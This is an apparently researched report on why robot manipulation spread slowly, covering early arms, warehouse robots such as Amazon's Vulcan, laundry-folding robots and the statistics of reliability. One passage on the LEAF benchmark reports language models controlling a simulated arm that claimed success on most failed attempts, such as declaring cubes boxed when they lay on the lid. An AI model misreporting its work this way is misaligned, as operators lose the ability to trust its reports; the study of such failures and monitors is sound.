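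Baxter's limited speed and precision seem to explain this better than perception or planning, which mattered little because Baxter mostly did simple work such as packing and loading machines. The springs that made it safe also made it slower and less exact than an ordinary arm, and repeatability is much of what a factory pays for. Universal Robots, a Danish company, sold stiffer arms that could also work near people and returned to a point within about a tenth of a millimetre. Price does not explain the difference, because these arms cost more than Baxter and the company had still sold around 25,000 of them by 2018. A Baxter customer also had to buy a gripper and present the parts in known places, so the cheap arm removed only some of the cost of a cell.

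### OpenAI's cube, 2019

OpenAI wanted to show that a robot could learn dexterity in simulation, so it tried to solve a Rubik's cube with a single five-fingered hand made by Shadow Robot. A standard solving program chose which face to turn next. The learned policy had to shift the cube around in the palm and turn its faces without dropping it.

Contact is hard to simulate accurately, so OpenAI trained the policy on many inaccurate simulations. Software varied the cube's size and weight, the friction of the fingers and many other properties, and widened the ranges whenever the policy was doing well. The training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated practice. A policy that works in thousands of slightly inaccurate simulations has a fair chance of working in the real world. This one did handle some surprises, including a rubber glove on the hand and researchers prodding the cube.

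The hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face turns to undo, and in 20% when it took 26, the hardest case. Each figure comes from ten attempts. They imply that the hand completed each turn, including the handling around it, roughly 94 to 97% of the time. Attempts still often failed because the hand had to make many turns in a row and one drop ended the attempt.

The main obstacle was contact. Perception was only partly solved, because the best results used a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. OpenAI's policy manipulated the cube without touch sensors, which Brooks considers essential for real dexterity. But it could handle only a cube, and another object or tool would have needed new training. The hand was also expensive and fragile. In 2021, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its robotics team. It said it could make faster progress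 in fields with more data. Other laboratories have since turned objects over in cheaper hands, with far less computing.

### The Roomba, from 2002

iRobot, which Brooks had cofounded, sold the Roomba for about $200. By Brooks's count in the *Robotics* talk, the number of iRobot robots in American homes rose from zero in the summer of 2002 to more than 3 million by December 2007. The company's total later passed 50 million worldwide.

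Early robot vacuums had no camera or map. They drove in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when they hit something, while downward-facing sensors kept them from falling down stairs. Brushes and suction picked up the dirt, so the robot never had to identify a crumb or decide how to hold it. If it missed a patch, it would probably cross it later, and a missed crumb did no harm. The owner did the manipulation, picking up socks and cables beforehand and emptying the bin afterwards. By clearing the floor, the owner in effect engineered the robot's environment in a few minutes, without hiring an engineer.

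The same talk listed the manual dexterity of a six-year-old child among the things that still needed research. Selling millions of floor robots had not brought it much closer. The Roomba's success also did not protect iRobot, which filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 under pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors. People kept buying robot vacuum cleaners even as iRobot failed, which is a reason not to infer too much about the technology from Rethink's closure.

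### Where the cases disagree

| Attempt | What seems to have held it back most | What its makers had solved or avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ernst's hand | Perception, then cost | Fixed positions for the objects |
| PR2 and towels | Speed at first, then perception of other garments | Contact, because cloth tolerates a rough grip |
| DARPA finals | Contact, broken hardware, operator error | Much of perception, which people supplied |
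| Amazon contests | Perception and errors | Planning, with a gantry; contact, with suction |
| Baxter and Sawyer | Precision and speed | The price of the arm and of programming it |
| OpenAI's cube | Contact | Planning, with a standard solver |

These explanations are judgements, because nobody ran the experiments that would separate the causes. The evidence is most mixed on whether the robots' bodies were good enough. The video of a person steering Stanford's PR1 suggests that they were. But at the DARPA finals, people also did much of the seeing and deciding, and the robots still did badly. Part of the difference is probably that the PR1 had wheels and its operator could work slowly, while many of the DARPA robots had to walk and all of them were timed.

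Researchers also disagreed about whether robots need human-like hands. In the Amazon survey, 15 of 25 teams agreed that robots could spread widely without them. They were probably right about taking a box off a shelf, since suction was enough to win the 2015 competition. But suction would not have been enough to turn the faces of OpenAI's cube or to use most tools. The evidence on price is mixed too. The Roomba could hardly have reached millions of homes at the price of a PR2, but Baxter was cheap and still lost to a more expensive arm.

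None of the five explanations fully accounts for the trouble robots had with a longer drill bit, a duck in a plastic bag or a sock among the towels. These failures look like the brittleness that Mason described, since perception, planning and contact were adequate for the situations the makers had prepared for. If so, better cameras or stronger fingers would each have helped a little, but neither would have been enough without an easy way to prepare robots for variation.

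It is also possible that nothing stalled. Brooks (2025) argues in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost. Warehouse picking roughly fits, since it went from a contest in 2015 to commercial use within about a decade. Ernst's hand fits only if the count starts when someone demonstrates the actual job, and sorting blocks on a table is not the same job as clearing a kitchen. Counted that way, the rule can fit almost any delay, but it cannot predict when robots will do a job that nobody has yet demonstrated.

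## Which jobs have robots taken on beyond fixed routines, and which not?

The order in which robots have taken on jobs beyond fixed routines is more informative than Brooks's ten-year rule, which cannot identify the next job they will learn. That order can help explain the long delay. If clumsy hands were the only obstacle, jobs that need a light touch would come last in factories and homes alike. If variety were the obstacle, robots would take on the same job early in a commercial laundry and late in a home.

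### How Epoch AI rated the jobs

Epoch AI's survey of early 2026 covers fourteen tasks in industry, homes and navigation. Epoch picked tasks that matter economically, use skills other jobs also need, and had been attempted by robots often enough to be judged. For each task, it considered the reliability, speed, cost and transfer of the best robot, whatever its shape, leaving out scripted and teleoperated robots. Eight of the tasks involve the kinds of manipulation that people most often hope robots will take over.

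| Task | Rating | What the best robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Worked in real warehouses | Movement around the site |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor | Validated in lab | Sorted for an hour, about four times slower than a worker | Real deployment |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts and shorts with 95% success, jeans and similar items with 75% | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
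| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put clothes away and made beds in homes absent from the training data | Success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped counters, cleaned a pan | One robot that does it all; cutlery is hard |
| Connecting cables in a PC | Significant limits in lab | Plugged in exposed connectors | Work inside the cramped case |
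| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | Held planks in place while a person drove the screws | Tools, small parts, the whole sequence |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Grilled meat and made a sandwich | Pasta, salad, new recipes |

The ratings depend a good deal on how Epoch AI defined each task. Its cooking task includes learning a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a robot arm that grills meat in a restaurant still gets the lowest rating. The parcel task requires a robot to tell cartons from plastic bags and turn each one so a scanner can read it, well enough to replace a worker. Epoch AI knew of no robot that did all this outside a demonstration.

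Simpler parcel handling had been in production for years. Amazon's Robin arms lift one parcel at a time off a pile with suction cups and set it on a mobile robot. According to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023), they were already handling up to 6 million parcels a day. Engineers first gave Robin rules such as "take the largest parcel", then trained a model on its past picks to predict which grasp would work. BTW Media reports that in a test with more than a million picks per method, the model succeeded 93.7% of the time and the best rule 92.3%. A failed pick usually means another try, so Amazon could deploy Robin before it was very good and improve it in use.

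### Results since the survey

Parcel sorting has the strongest case for a higher rating. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) includes a May 2026 photograph of a humanoid sorting parcels at a China Post site in Guangzhou. If the robot was doing this work routinely, parcel sorting has reached the pilot stage, but the photograph doesn't show whether it was.

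Other results concern transfer, which Epoch AI called the main bottleneck. The robotics company Generalist says its GEN-1.5 model can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world manipulation, which follows spoken-style instructions in places it has not encountered before. Epoch AI's remark that companies rarely demonstrate transfer is starting to look outdated. The ratings probably still hold, because they are for whole jobs. Learning a short movement from one example would help with the recipe requirement in the cooking task, but making a pasta dish also involves many steps, hot pans and a time limit.

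### How Vulcan works

Amazon keeps much of its stock in fabric pods, shelving units about 2.5 metres tall that small mobile robots carry to workers. Workers put items into these pods more than 14 billion times a year. Elastic bands across the front of each compartment stop the products from falling out. Earlier robots could not feel a soft barrier like this, so they either made an emergency stop or smashed through it (Fortune, 2025). Amazon's two Vulcan robots take over some of the work, one putting products into the pods and the other taking them out.

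*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot that puts products away. A worker first removes damaged goods and liquids and lays the rest on a conveyor, which feeds three robots. Each robot keeps up to 32 products in a rack. When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it. Software estimates how much room the robot could make in each compartment by pushing the contents aside, then matches a product to a compartment.

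Next, a small arm presses a foam disc onto the product and turns it to the correct angle, while another arm hooks the elastic bands open. The main arm holds the product between two paddles. A thin aluminium plank slides out of its gripper and pushes the compartment's contents to one side, while force sensors measure the resistance. Conveyor belts built into the paddles then feed the product into the gap. Amazon's engineers built a separate machine for each part of a job that a person does with two hands.

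The robot also gets to choose. With up to 32 products and 52 compartments, it can start with the easy combinations. The software looks for the attempt with the highest expected rate of work:

expected rate = p(N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p)N/(T + t₀)

Here *N* is the number of products put away so far, *T* is the time taken so far, *p* is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, and *t₁* and *t₀* are the times a success and a failure would take. Putting a product into free space succeeded on 91% of attempts, but pushing things aside first succeeded on only 67% and took longer. At the measured times, a robot that only put products into free space would put away about 290 an hour, and one that always pushed things aside first would put away about 156, not counting the time to change pods. A household robot that has to put a particular cup in a particular cupboard can't choose an easier placement.

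Vulcan succeeded in 86% of a batch of 100,000 attempts. In another 9%, the product stayed safely in the gripper, but the robot wasted a whole cycle of 18 to 20 seconds. It dropped something in 3.8% of attempts and damaged something in 0.24%. At its working speed, it drops about ten items an hour, and a person has to deal with each one. The robots averaged 224 products an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Hudson and colleagues designed the system for 300. They think expanding it depends mainly on reducing drops and damage, and much less on reducing the failures that only waste time.

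Taking products out is harder in one respect, because the robot must pick the particular item the customer ordered. *Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes how Amazon screens the orders first. Software uses photographs of the compartment to check whether it can recognise the item, whether anything blocks it, whether there is room to lift it over the compartment's lip, and whether a suction cup could hold it. Orders that fail any of these checks go to people. Of the items that reached the robot, the share it could not find a safe way to pick fell from more than 60% to 19% after Amazon added the screening.

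One arm then opens the bands and another reaches in with a suction cup and a camera. A conveyor rises to just below the compartment to catch the item as it comes out. The camera keeps tracking the item, so the arm can try again if the suction slips or push back a neighbouring item that starts to come out too. These corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

That 91% counts only the items the robot tried to pick. Between January and March 2025, Amazon sent it 6,561 orders, after screening out the hardest ones. It attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, or 71.5% of the orders sent. Each order it does not attempt also requires an extra trip, because a mobile robot has to carry the whole pod to a person.

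### Stretch, Blue Jay and Sparrow

Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot, unloads boxes from trailers and shipping containers. It has a wheeled base, cameras, and one arm with suction pads at the end. The cameras find the boxes, and the arm pulls them out and puts them on a conveyor. Epoch AI estimates that Stretch costs $300,000 to $500,000 and says it appears to work faster than people in the warehouses of the clothing company Gap. The boxes differ in size and weight, but nearly all have flat sides, and the trailer walls keep them in a known space. The warehouse provides the conveyor, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the trailer.

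Epoch AI cites Vulcan and Stretch as evidence for giving warehouse picking its top rating, but neither robot clearly meets the survey's definition, which requires more than 99% reliability with objects ranging from cardboard boxes to bags of crisps. Vulcan handles that range, but its published success rates are well below 99%. Stretch is fully on sale but handles only boxes. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such warehouse robots exceed 99% reliability, and Vulcan may have improved since early 2025. Still, the rating seems to fit boxes and parcels better than loose goods.

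Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, but only a few thousand were arms that handle goods or parcels, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Most of the rest carry things around. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to expand Vulcan in 2027.

Amazon has also dropped a robot, Blue Jay. Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025) describes it as a set of coordinated arms that combined three workstations in one and could handle about 75% of the types of item Amazon stores. Engineers tried dozens of prototypes in simulation and took it from concept to production in just over a year, whereas earlier Amazon robots had taken three or more. By late February 2026 Amazon had added a note to the announcement saying it no longer used Blue Jay. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue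 Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) dates the withdrawal to January and draws a lesson about cost, complexity and the difficulty of expanding beyond a test site.

Amazon's note gives no reason, but the range of items Blue Jay could handle is unlikely to be why. Amazon says that Vulcan can also handle about three quarters of its products, and it is expanding Vulcan. A forecaster who judged the two robots by what they could pick up would have expected them to do equally well. Amazon also ended Blue Jay despite its faster development.

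Amazon also uses foundation models on an arm called Sparrow, which moves individual products between containers. Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge of Amazon's robotics, said in October 2026 that the models help the arm handle the variety of goods, 虎嗅网 reports. Amazon says that Sparrow can handle more than 200 million different products. BTW Media points out that this figure doesn't measure how often the arm refuses a product or needs a person's help. Refusals accounted for most of the gap between Vulcan's 91% and 71.5%.

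### What the early jobs have in common

Five traits seem to separate the jobs that robots took on early from those they have not taken on. The early jobs tolerate small errors, consist of one step, allow recovery from failures, happen on a site the owner can control, and recur in large numbers. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Job | Tolerates error | One step | Recoverable | Controllable site | High volume | Progress |
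|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes and parcels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Routine use |
| Picking and storing loose goods | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Growing use |
| Folding towels in a commercial laundry | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Early commercial use |
| Folding clothes at home | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Lab |
| Tidying a bedroom | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Lab |
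| Cleaning a kitchen | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Separate skills |
| Connecting cables in a PC | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Separate skills |
| Assembling furniture at home | No | No | Partly | No | No | Fragments |
| Cooking at home | Partly | No | No | No | No | Fragments |

In a commercial laundry, a DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Epoch AI reports nothing comparable for mixed household clothing. The two tasks are physically similar, and a rough grip works for both. The main differences are that a laundry handles many nearly identical towels and can feed them to the robot the same way each time, so variety explains the gap better than a lack of dexterity does.

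Robots are further along at tidying bedrooms than at kitchen work, and the site cannot explain the difference because both rooms are in the same homes. A misplaced pillow does no harm, and the robot can pick it up again. In a kitchen, glasses can break and food sticks to pans. Cooking must also be timed, and a robot cannot undo an overcooked meal.

High volume matters, as it did in the factory, because someone has to pay for the engineering. Vulcan needed its own conveyors, grippers and recognition software, which makes sense only for a company that stores billions of items a year. It also needed many real attempts to learn from. A job done once a day in each of a million homes is common in total, but no single owner has enough volume to justify a station like Vulcan's.

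The evidence for the traits is weaker than the table suggests. The traits come from the same jobs they are supposed to explain, and they tend to occur together. Sites with a high volume of work are nearly always controlled by one company, so the table can't show which matters more. A fairer test is a job whose outcome we would expect the traits to predict wrongly.

### Humanoids in battery and garment plants

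Connector work at the battery maker CATL is such a job. Plugs need precise positioning, and the cables attached to them bend and twist, so a forecaster relying on error tolerance would have expected robots to take on this work late. Yet CATL reports 99% reliability from its humanoids. The job has the other four traits. The robot performs one step, many times a day, on a line that CATL controls, and a worker or a test can usually catch a loose plug before the battery leaves the plant. If the company's figure is right, tolerance for error matters less than the other traits, because a controlled site can make up for much of its absence, for example by leaving sockets exposed. The same kind of work inside a PC case, which isn't arranged for robots, is still in the laboratory.

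Garment plants are a more surprising case, since manufacturers have struggled for decades to automate cloth handling. Aitu, an intelligent sewing company in Zhejiang, is testing humanoids that separate two pieces of fabric and position them for sewing. In People's Daily Online, its general manager, Lou Lingtong, compares the work to picking up tofu. Aitu says that for one type of product and one type of fabric, its robots separate the pieces correctly 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing meets the quality standard. Based on trials at a few manufacturers, it estimates that a robot will pay for itself in about 18 months.

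The traits fit this case fairly well. The humanoids load fabric into sewing machines and presses, one station at a time, and the machines do the exact work, so the robots need only moderate accuracy. If a robot fails to separate two pieces, it can often try again. But softness, which makes this job difficult, is not one of the traits. Lou says that the robots still cannot run a whole production flow without people, and a robot trained on one fabric may struggle with another. Garment factories change fabrics often, so the volume of work on any one fabric is smaller than total output suggests.

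The same report describes a humanoid-style robot that cuts threads into holes in seat-belt parts and reduced the time per part from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. But scripted arms have handled metal parts on controlled lines for decades. A robot's shape does not show whether its job goes beyond a fixed routine, so a forecaster who counted humanoids in factories would mix fixed-routine work with other work.

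### Has warehouse picking left the engineered environment?

*The Box Does Half the Picking* (atomsfrontier, 2026), a newsletter article, argues that Amazon has not moved its robots beyond fixed routines and has only built a larger factory cell. Its example is Amazon's newer storage system, Sequoia, which keeps products in rigid, identically shaped, open-topped plastic totes. Sparrow can pick from these totes with a camera and suction cups, without a sense of touch. Amazon removed much of the clutter in advance, as a bowl feeder does for pins. Even Vulcan, which works in the messier fabric pods, relies on mobile robots to bring the shelves, a dedicated arm to open the bands, software to turn away difficult orders, and people to do the picks it rejects.

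A warehouse is only partly an engineered environment in the strict sense, where the same objects are always in the same places. The compartments stay in known positions, but their contents change all day. A single building can hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive constantly, with only approximate weights and sizes on record. No one programs Vulcan with a position for each product or makes a gripper to fit it.

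The pump cell had to recover its whole cost from one pin, whereas Amazon can spread the cost of a Vulcan station over everything that passes through it. A product that sells only ten copies a year therefore costs about as much to handle as any other, which scripted robots never achieved. Picking robots can now handle varied objects, but they still work in a fixed place.

This distinction limits what we can infer from Amazon's success. It is good evidence about parcel depots, hospital stores and supermarket stockrooms, where one owner controls how the shelves are set up and can have a person handle the items the robot rejects. It is much weaker evidence about homes. Roomba owners did rearrange their floors for a robot, but that took a few minutes. Setting up a kitchen like Vulcan's workplace would require standard cupboards, a second arm to open them, and someone on call to handle about a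 quarter of the dishes.

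## How reliable must a robot be before it is useful?

The reliability a robot needs depends on who has to fix its failures and how long that takes. Amazon could use its picking robot Vulcan in early 2025 even though it completed only about 70% of the orders it received, because people elsewhere in the building picked the rest. In a household, the person who bought the robot has to deal with its failures. If fixing one failure takes as long as nine successes save, a robot that works nine times in ten saves its owner no time.

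### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a robot moves ten dirty dishes from a table into a dishwasher. If picking up a dish and putting it down count as one step each, the job has 20 steps. Let *p* be the probability that the robot completes any one step, and assume for now that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. The robot then gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through a job of *n* steps with probability

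P = pⁿ

If clearing a table takes 20 steps, a robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time clears it without a failure only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, so it still fails almost one evening in five. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 98% of the time. To clear the table without a failure 99% of the time, it could fail at only one step in 2,000.

The steps in a real job are rarely independent. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, points out that robots often fail when they chain together skills that each work well alone, because one skill can make the next impossible. For example, a robot might succeed in putting a pan in the rack, but at an angle that stops the rack from sliding in. Failures can also cluster, which lets a robot finish more jobs at the same average success rate per step. If a robot fails every step in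 one kitchen in ten and none in the other nine, it succeeds at 90% of steps and also finishes 90% of its jobs. A buyer can't work out the job success rate from the step success rate without knowing how the failures are spread.

The formula also treats every failed step as the end of the job, which is true only for a robot that can't fix its own mistakes.

### How many robots one person can look after

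Suppose a warehouse robot makes 300 picks an hour and stops at each failure until a helper clears it, which takes two minutes. If *p* is the success rate per pick, the robot stops 300 × (1 − *p*) times for every hour it runs.

| Success rate per pick | Stops per hour | Helper's minutes per robot, per hour | Most robots one person can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 95% | 15 | 30 | 2 |
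| 99% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 |

At 90% reliability, every hour of the robot's work takes an hour of the helper's time. A person could have made the 300 picks by hand in that hour, so the robot saves no labour, even if the robot is free. The table also shows why engineers talk about "nines". Going from 90% to 99% cuts the helper's work by a factor of ten.

The last column is a maximum because robots don't stop on a schedule, and some will stop while the helper is busy with another. With ten robots at 99%, if stops come at random and repair times vary around two minutes, a standard queueing model puts about two robots out of action at any moment. A manager who wants them all running will have to give each person fewer robots. The stowing version of Vulcan dropped about ten items an hour, which at two minutes a drop would have limited one person to three robots.

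### What a failure costs

Two minutes of someone's time is only one possible cost. Let *h* be the cost of doing one item by hand, *r* the robot's cost per attempt, and *c* the average cost of a failure, including the work of finishing the item. The robot pays for itself when

r + (1 − p)c < h

which means that its success rate has to exceed

p* = 1 − (h − r)/c

Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and handles 300 items an hour, which comes to 10 cents an item, and the robot costs 4 cents an attempt. These numbers are invented, but the effect of *c* doesn't depend much on them.

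| What one failure does | Cost | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a towel, which a worker picks up in 15 seconds | $0.125 | 52% |
| Stops the robot for two minutes of a worker's time | $1 | 94% |
| Does the same and ruins a $20 product | $21 | 99.7% |
| Jams a line and idles ten workers for five minutes | $25 | 99.8% |

The same robot could be worth using in a laundry but not on an assembly line, because the consequences of failure differ. This is probably why Vulcan's engineers gave higher priority to avoiding drops and damage than to avoiding attempts that only wasted time.

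Failures in surgery are so harmful that no plausible saving makes up for them. Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival*, an opinion piece by the head of a data company, describes a research team that had a da Vinci surgical robot stitch tissue on its own. But in hospitals, surgeons still control every movement of these robots.

### How many trials prove a rate

A company that advertises 99% has to have run enough trials to know. Suppose a robot completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and for small *n* even a mediocre robot has a fair chance. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for *f*:

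(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Twenty clean trials therefore show only that the robot fails less than about 14% of the time. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that a pilot of 300 runs without an incident supports a bound of only about 1%. Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 clean runs.

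A warehouse robot making 300 picks an hour could complete those 3,000 attempts in ten hours. A robot that clears one family's table every evening would need more than eight years, although a thousand of them in different homes could do it in three days. A high volume of work therefore makes reliability much faster to prove, and it also helps to pay for the engineering.

Laboratory tests are usually far smaller. *RoboLab* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark, estimates that a success rate near 90% is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way after ten trials, and by 6 points after a hundred. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, quotes a warning that there is "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring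 statistical noise".

Breakdowns of a large test have the same problem. Sunday, a company developing a home robot, reports that its ACT-2 model folded 99.1% of 785 garments in homes that were not in its training data. The plausible range for that figure is narrow, roughly 98% to 99.6%. But in humanoid.guide's breakdown by garment type, the 100% for sleeveless tops comes from seven garments, so the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 35%.

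These calculations all assume that the trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be, because they share setups, operators or one continuous run. If a robot folds the same batch of cloth all day under the same lights, the results are weaker evidence of how it will perform in another building than the number of folds implies.

### DYNA's napkins and towels

Dyna Robotics, a Californian company, has published some of the best-known reliability figures for a learned policy. In 2025 it ran a pair of fixed arms for 24 hours with its DYNA-1 model. For each napkin, the robot had to take one from a stack, fold it four times and put it in a bin, as Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, describes. It folded more than 850 at 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and nobody stepping in. (Early reports gave a count of more than 700.)

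A 99.4% success rate over 850 napkins means about five failures, and by the usual statistics the true rate was probably between 98.6% and 99.8%. That is enough to trust the claim of roughly 99% for this napkin on this table. The robot also ran for 24 hours without an intervention, but by the rule above, the true rate could still be as high as one every eight hours, or one per shift. Dyna also chose which run to publish, so the robot's typical performance may be worse.

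The run is more impressive as evidence of endurance. If every failed napkin had halted the robot, a policy with a 99.4% success rate would have stopped about once every five hours, and its chance of getting through 850 napkins without a stop would have been under 1%. Dyna's robot failed a few times but kept working. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said that many other models ran into errors a few hours into a shift and needed a person to fix them. Robotics and Automation News (2025) similarly describes rival models as leveling off at around 80% on complex tasks and getting into states they can't escape. Both descriptions come from the launch of a competing product, but they are consistent with the chain formula.

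Dyna's robots then folded 200,000 towels in three months of commercial work, or about 2,200 a day. The 1% that failed the quality check left someone about 22 a day to refold, which takes a few minutes. Towel folding is therefore a good business for a robot whose work passes 99% of the time, though the figures don't include how often a person had to restart it. Faisal (2026), in *Napkin-Folding Robot Startup Dyna Robotics Eyes $3 Billion Valuation*, reports that by August 2026 Dyna's robots were also starting work at the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung, after folding nearly 1,600 napkins a day.

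A robot's success rate also depends on who decides what counts as success. When Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, it said that both the new model and its predecessor, DYNA-1, completed their tasks 99.9% of the time in real-world evaluations. But at a customer's site where neither had trained, only 87% of DYNA-2's work and 46% of DYNA-1's met the customer's quality standard. At that rate, a laundry using DYNA-1 would have to redo about half its folding. The meaning of the 99% reliability that Generalist reports for its GEN-1 model (Ars Technica, *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*, 2026) likewise depends on whether the company or a customer judged the results.

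### Recovering from mistakes

Let *q* be the share of its own failures that a robot notices and fixes. A person then has to step in on only

(1 − p)(1 − q)

of the attempts. Compare a robot that succeeds first time on 99% of picks but never recovers with one that succeeds first time on only 90% but fixes 95% of its mistakes. The clumsier robot needs help on 0.5% of picks, half as often as the other, so one person can look after twice as many. It loses some time to the repairs, but robot time is cheaper than a helper's. Improving *q* also helps in a long job, because a mistake that the robot fixes doesn't break the chain.

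Most tests of robot policies measure only *p*. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, starts each attempt from a tidy scene, and the best policies now score close to 100%. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 2,178 test scenarios from failures that occurred naturally when several such policies ran, then tested whether six models could finish the task from the point where it had gone wrong. Every model's performance fell by more than half. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, averaged 97.1% on the ordinary tasks and 20.8% on the failures.

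The scenarios have four levels of difficulty. At the first, the object hasn't moved and the robot only has to try again. At the second, the object has shifted and the robot has to change its grasp. At the third, the robot must first correct a problem, such as a bowl it knocked out of place. At the fourth, the failure has disturbed something else that now blocks the task, and the robot has to clear it away. OpenVLA-OFT recovered from between 39% and 57% of failures at the easiest level and between 0% and 9% at the hardest, depending on the set of tasks.

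This is the drift that affects policies trained by copying people, and the usual remedy is to record corrections. Liu and colleagues had people steer the robot through 3,184 recoveries and added the recordings to the training data. OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate rose to 25.4%, but its score on the ordinary tasks fell slightly, to 96.6%, so the extra data did little to fix the mistakes it made in normal work. Giving the model a picture of the starting scene helped about as much, presumably because it could then compare that picture with the current scene.

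Part of the fall from 97% to 21% comes from how the scenarios were chosen. All of them are situations in which a policy had already failed, so they are harder than average. The test is also simulated, and the six models date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, it measures something that the ordinary score misses, and the models ranked differently on it. One model scored 14 points higher than another on a set of ordinary tasks but 5 points lower on the failures from the same set.

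Newer general-purpose models do much better. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated arm by issuing commands and looking at camera images. Each of the 40 tasks hid a trap, such as a lock that turns the wrong way, so repeating the first plan would not work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 50% of first attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.5%. Astra held the object on its first grasp only 40% of the time, against 68% for Opus 5.5, but made up for this by fixing its own slips twice as often. In 87% of its successful first attempts, Astra made a mistake and repaired it.

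Astra reached 86.7% success within three attempts, but on most tasks the testers reset the scene between attempts. In a home, a person would have to put everything back, so the 50% figure better indicates how Astra would perform alone. The approach is also slow because the model reasons about every move.

In two tasks where failure was hard to see, the models reported success on 85% of their failed attempts. In one case Opus 5.5 was supposed to put blue cubes in a box with a clear lid on it. When the arm stopped early, the model assumed it had reached the bottom of the box, released the cubes, and reported them in place, though they lay on the lid. When Xie and colleagues restarted failed attempts on the harder traps and told Opus 5.5 the hidden cause, it recovered 93% of the time, compared with 43% without the hint. So it could usually carry out the repair but had trouble working out what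 had gone wrong.

An unnoticed failure can do far more harm than a stop, because nobody comes to fix it until it has caused another problem. Agia's dissertation describes Sentinel, a separate monitor that checks a policy in two ways. One part checks whether the movements the policy plans contradict each other from one moment to the next, a sign of erratic behaviour. The other part shows video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks whether the task is progressing, which catches a robot that has stalled without moving erratically. Together they detected over 97% of failures in tests on simulated and real robots. A monitor like this can raise *q* only if the robot can also make the repair. Otherwise it turns a hidden failure into a call for help, which is still an improvement.

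### Slow robots at home, and helpers at a distance

The case for tolerating imperfect robots is strongest when extra working time costs little. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a robot from the French start-up Gobano worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry at 68% of a person's speed, with 99.5% success. In that shift it folded about as many towels as a person would in a day and a half. Gobano stresses that the robot detects and corrects its mistakes without a minder, which a long unattended shift requires.

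In a home, speed matters even less. Epoch AI argues that a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time, and that one that does laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market even at around $20,000. Some home robots already cost less. PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) gives the price of Weave's Isaac 1, which folds laundry and tidies rooms, as $7,999, or $449 a month. If it saved its owner half an hour of chores a day, the subscription would cost about $30 for each hour saved. If the owner then spent ten of those minutes fixing its mistakes, the cost would rise to about $45.

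This argument is right about laundry, where a badly folded shirt does almost no harm. At Sunday's 99.1% success rate, about one in four 30-garment loads would contain a failure, and few people would notice. The argument is weaker for the kitchen. To finish a 20-step clean-up 90% of the time, a robot that cannot recover from mistakes must get each step right about 99.5% of the time. A failure, though rare, may also leave a broken glass on the floor.

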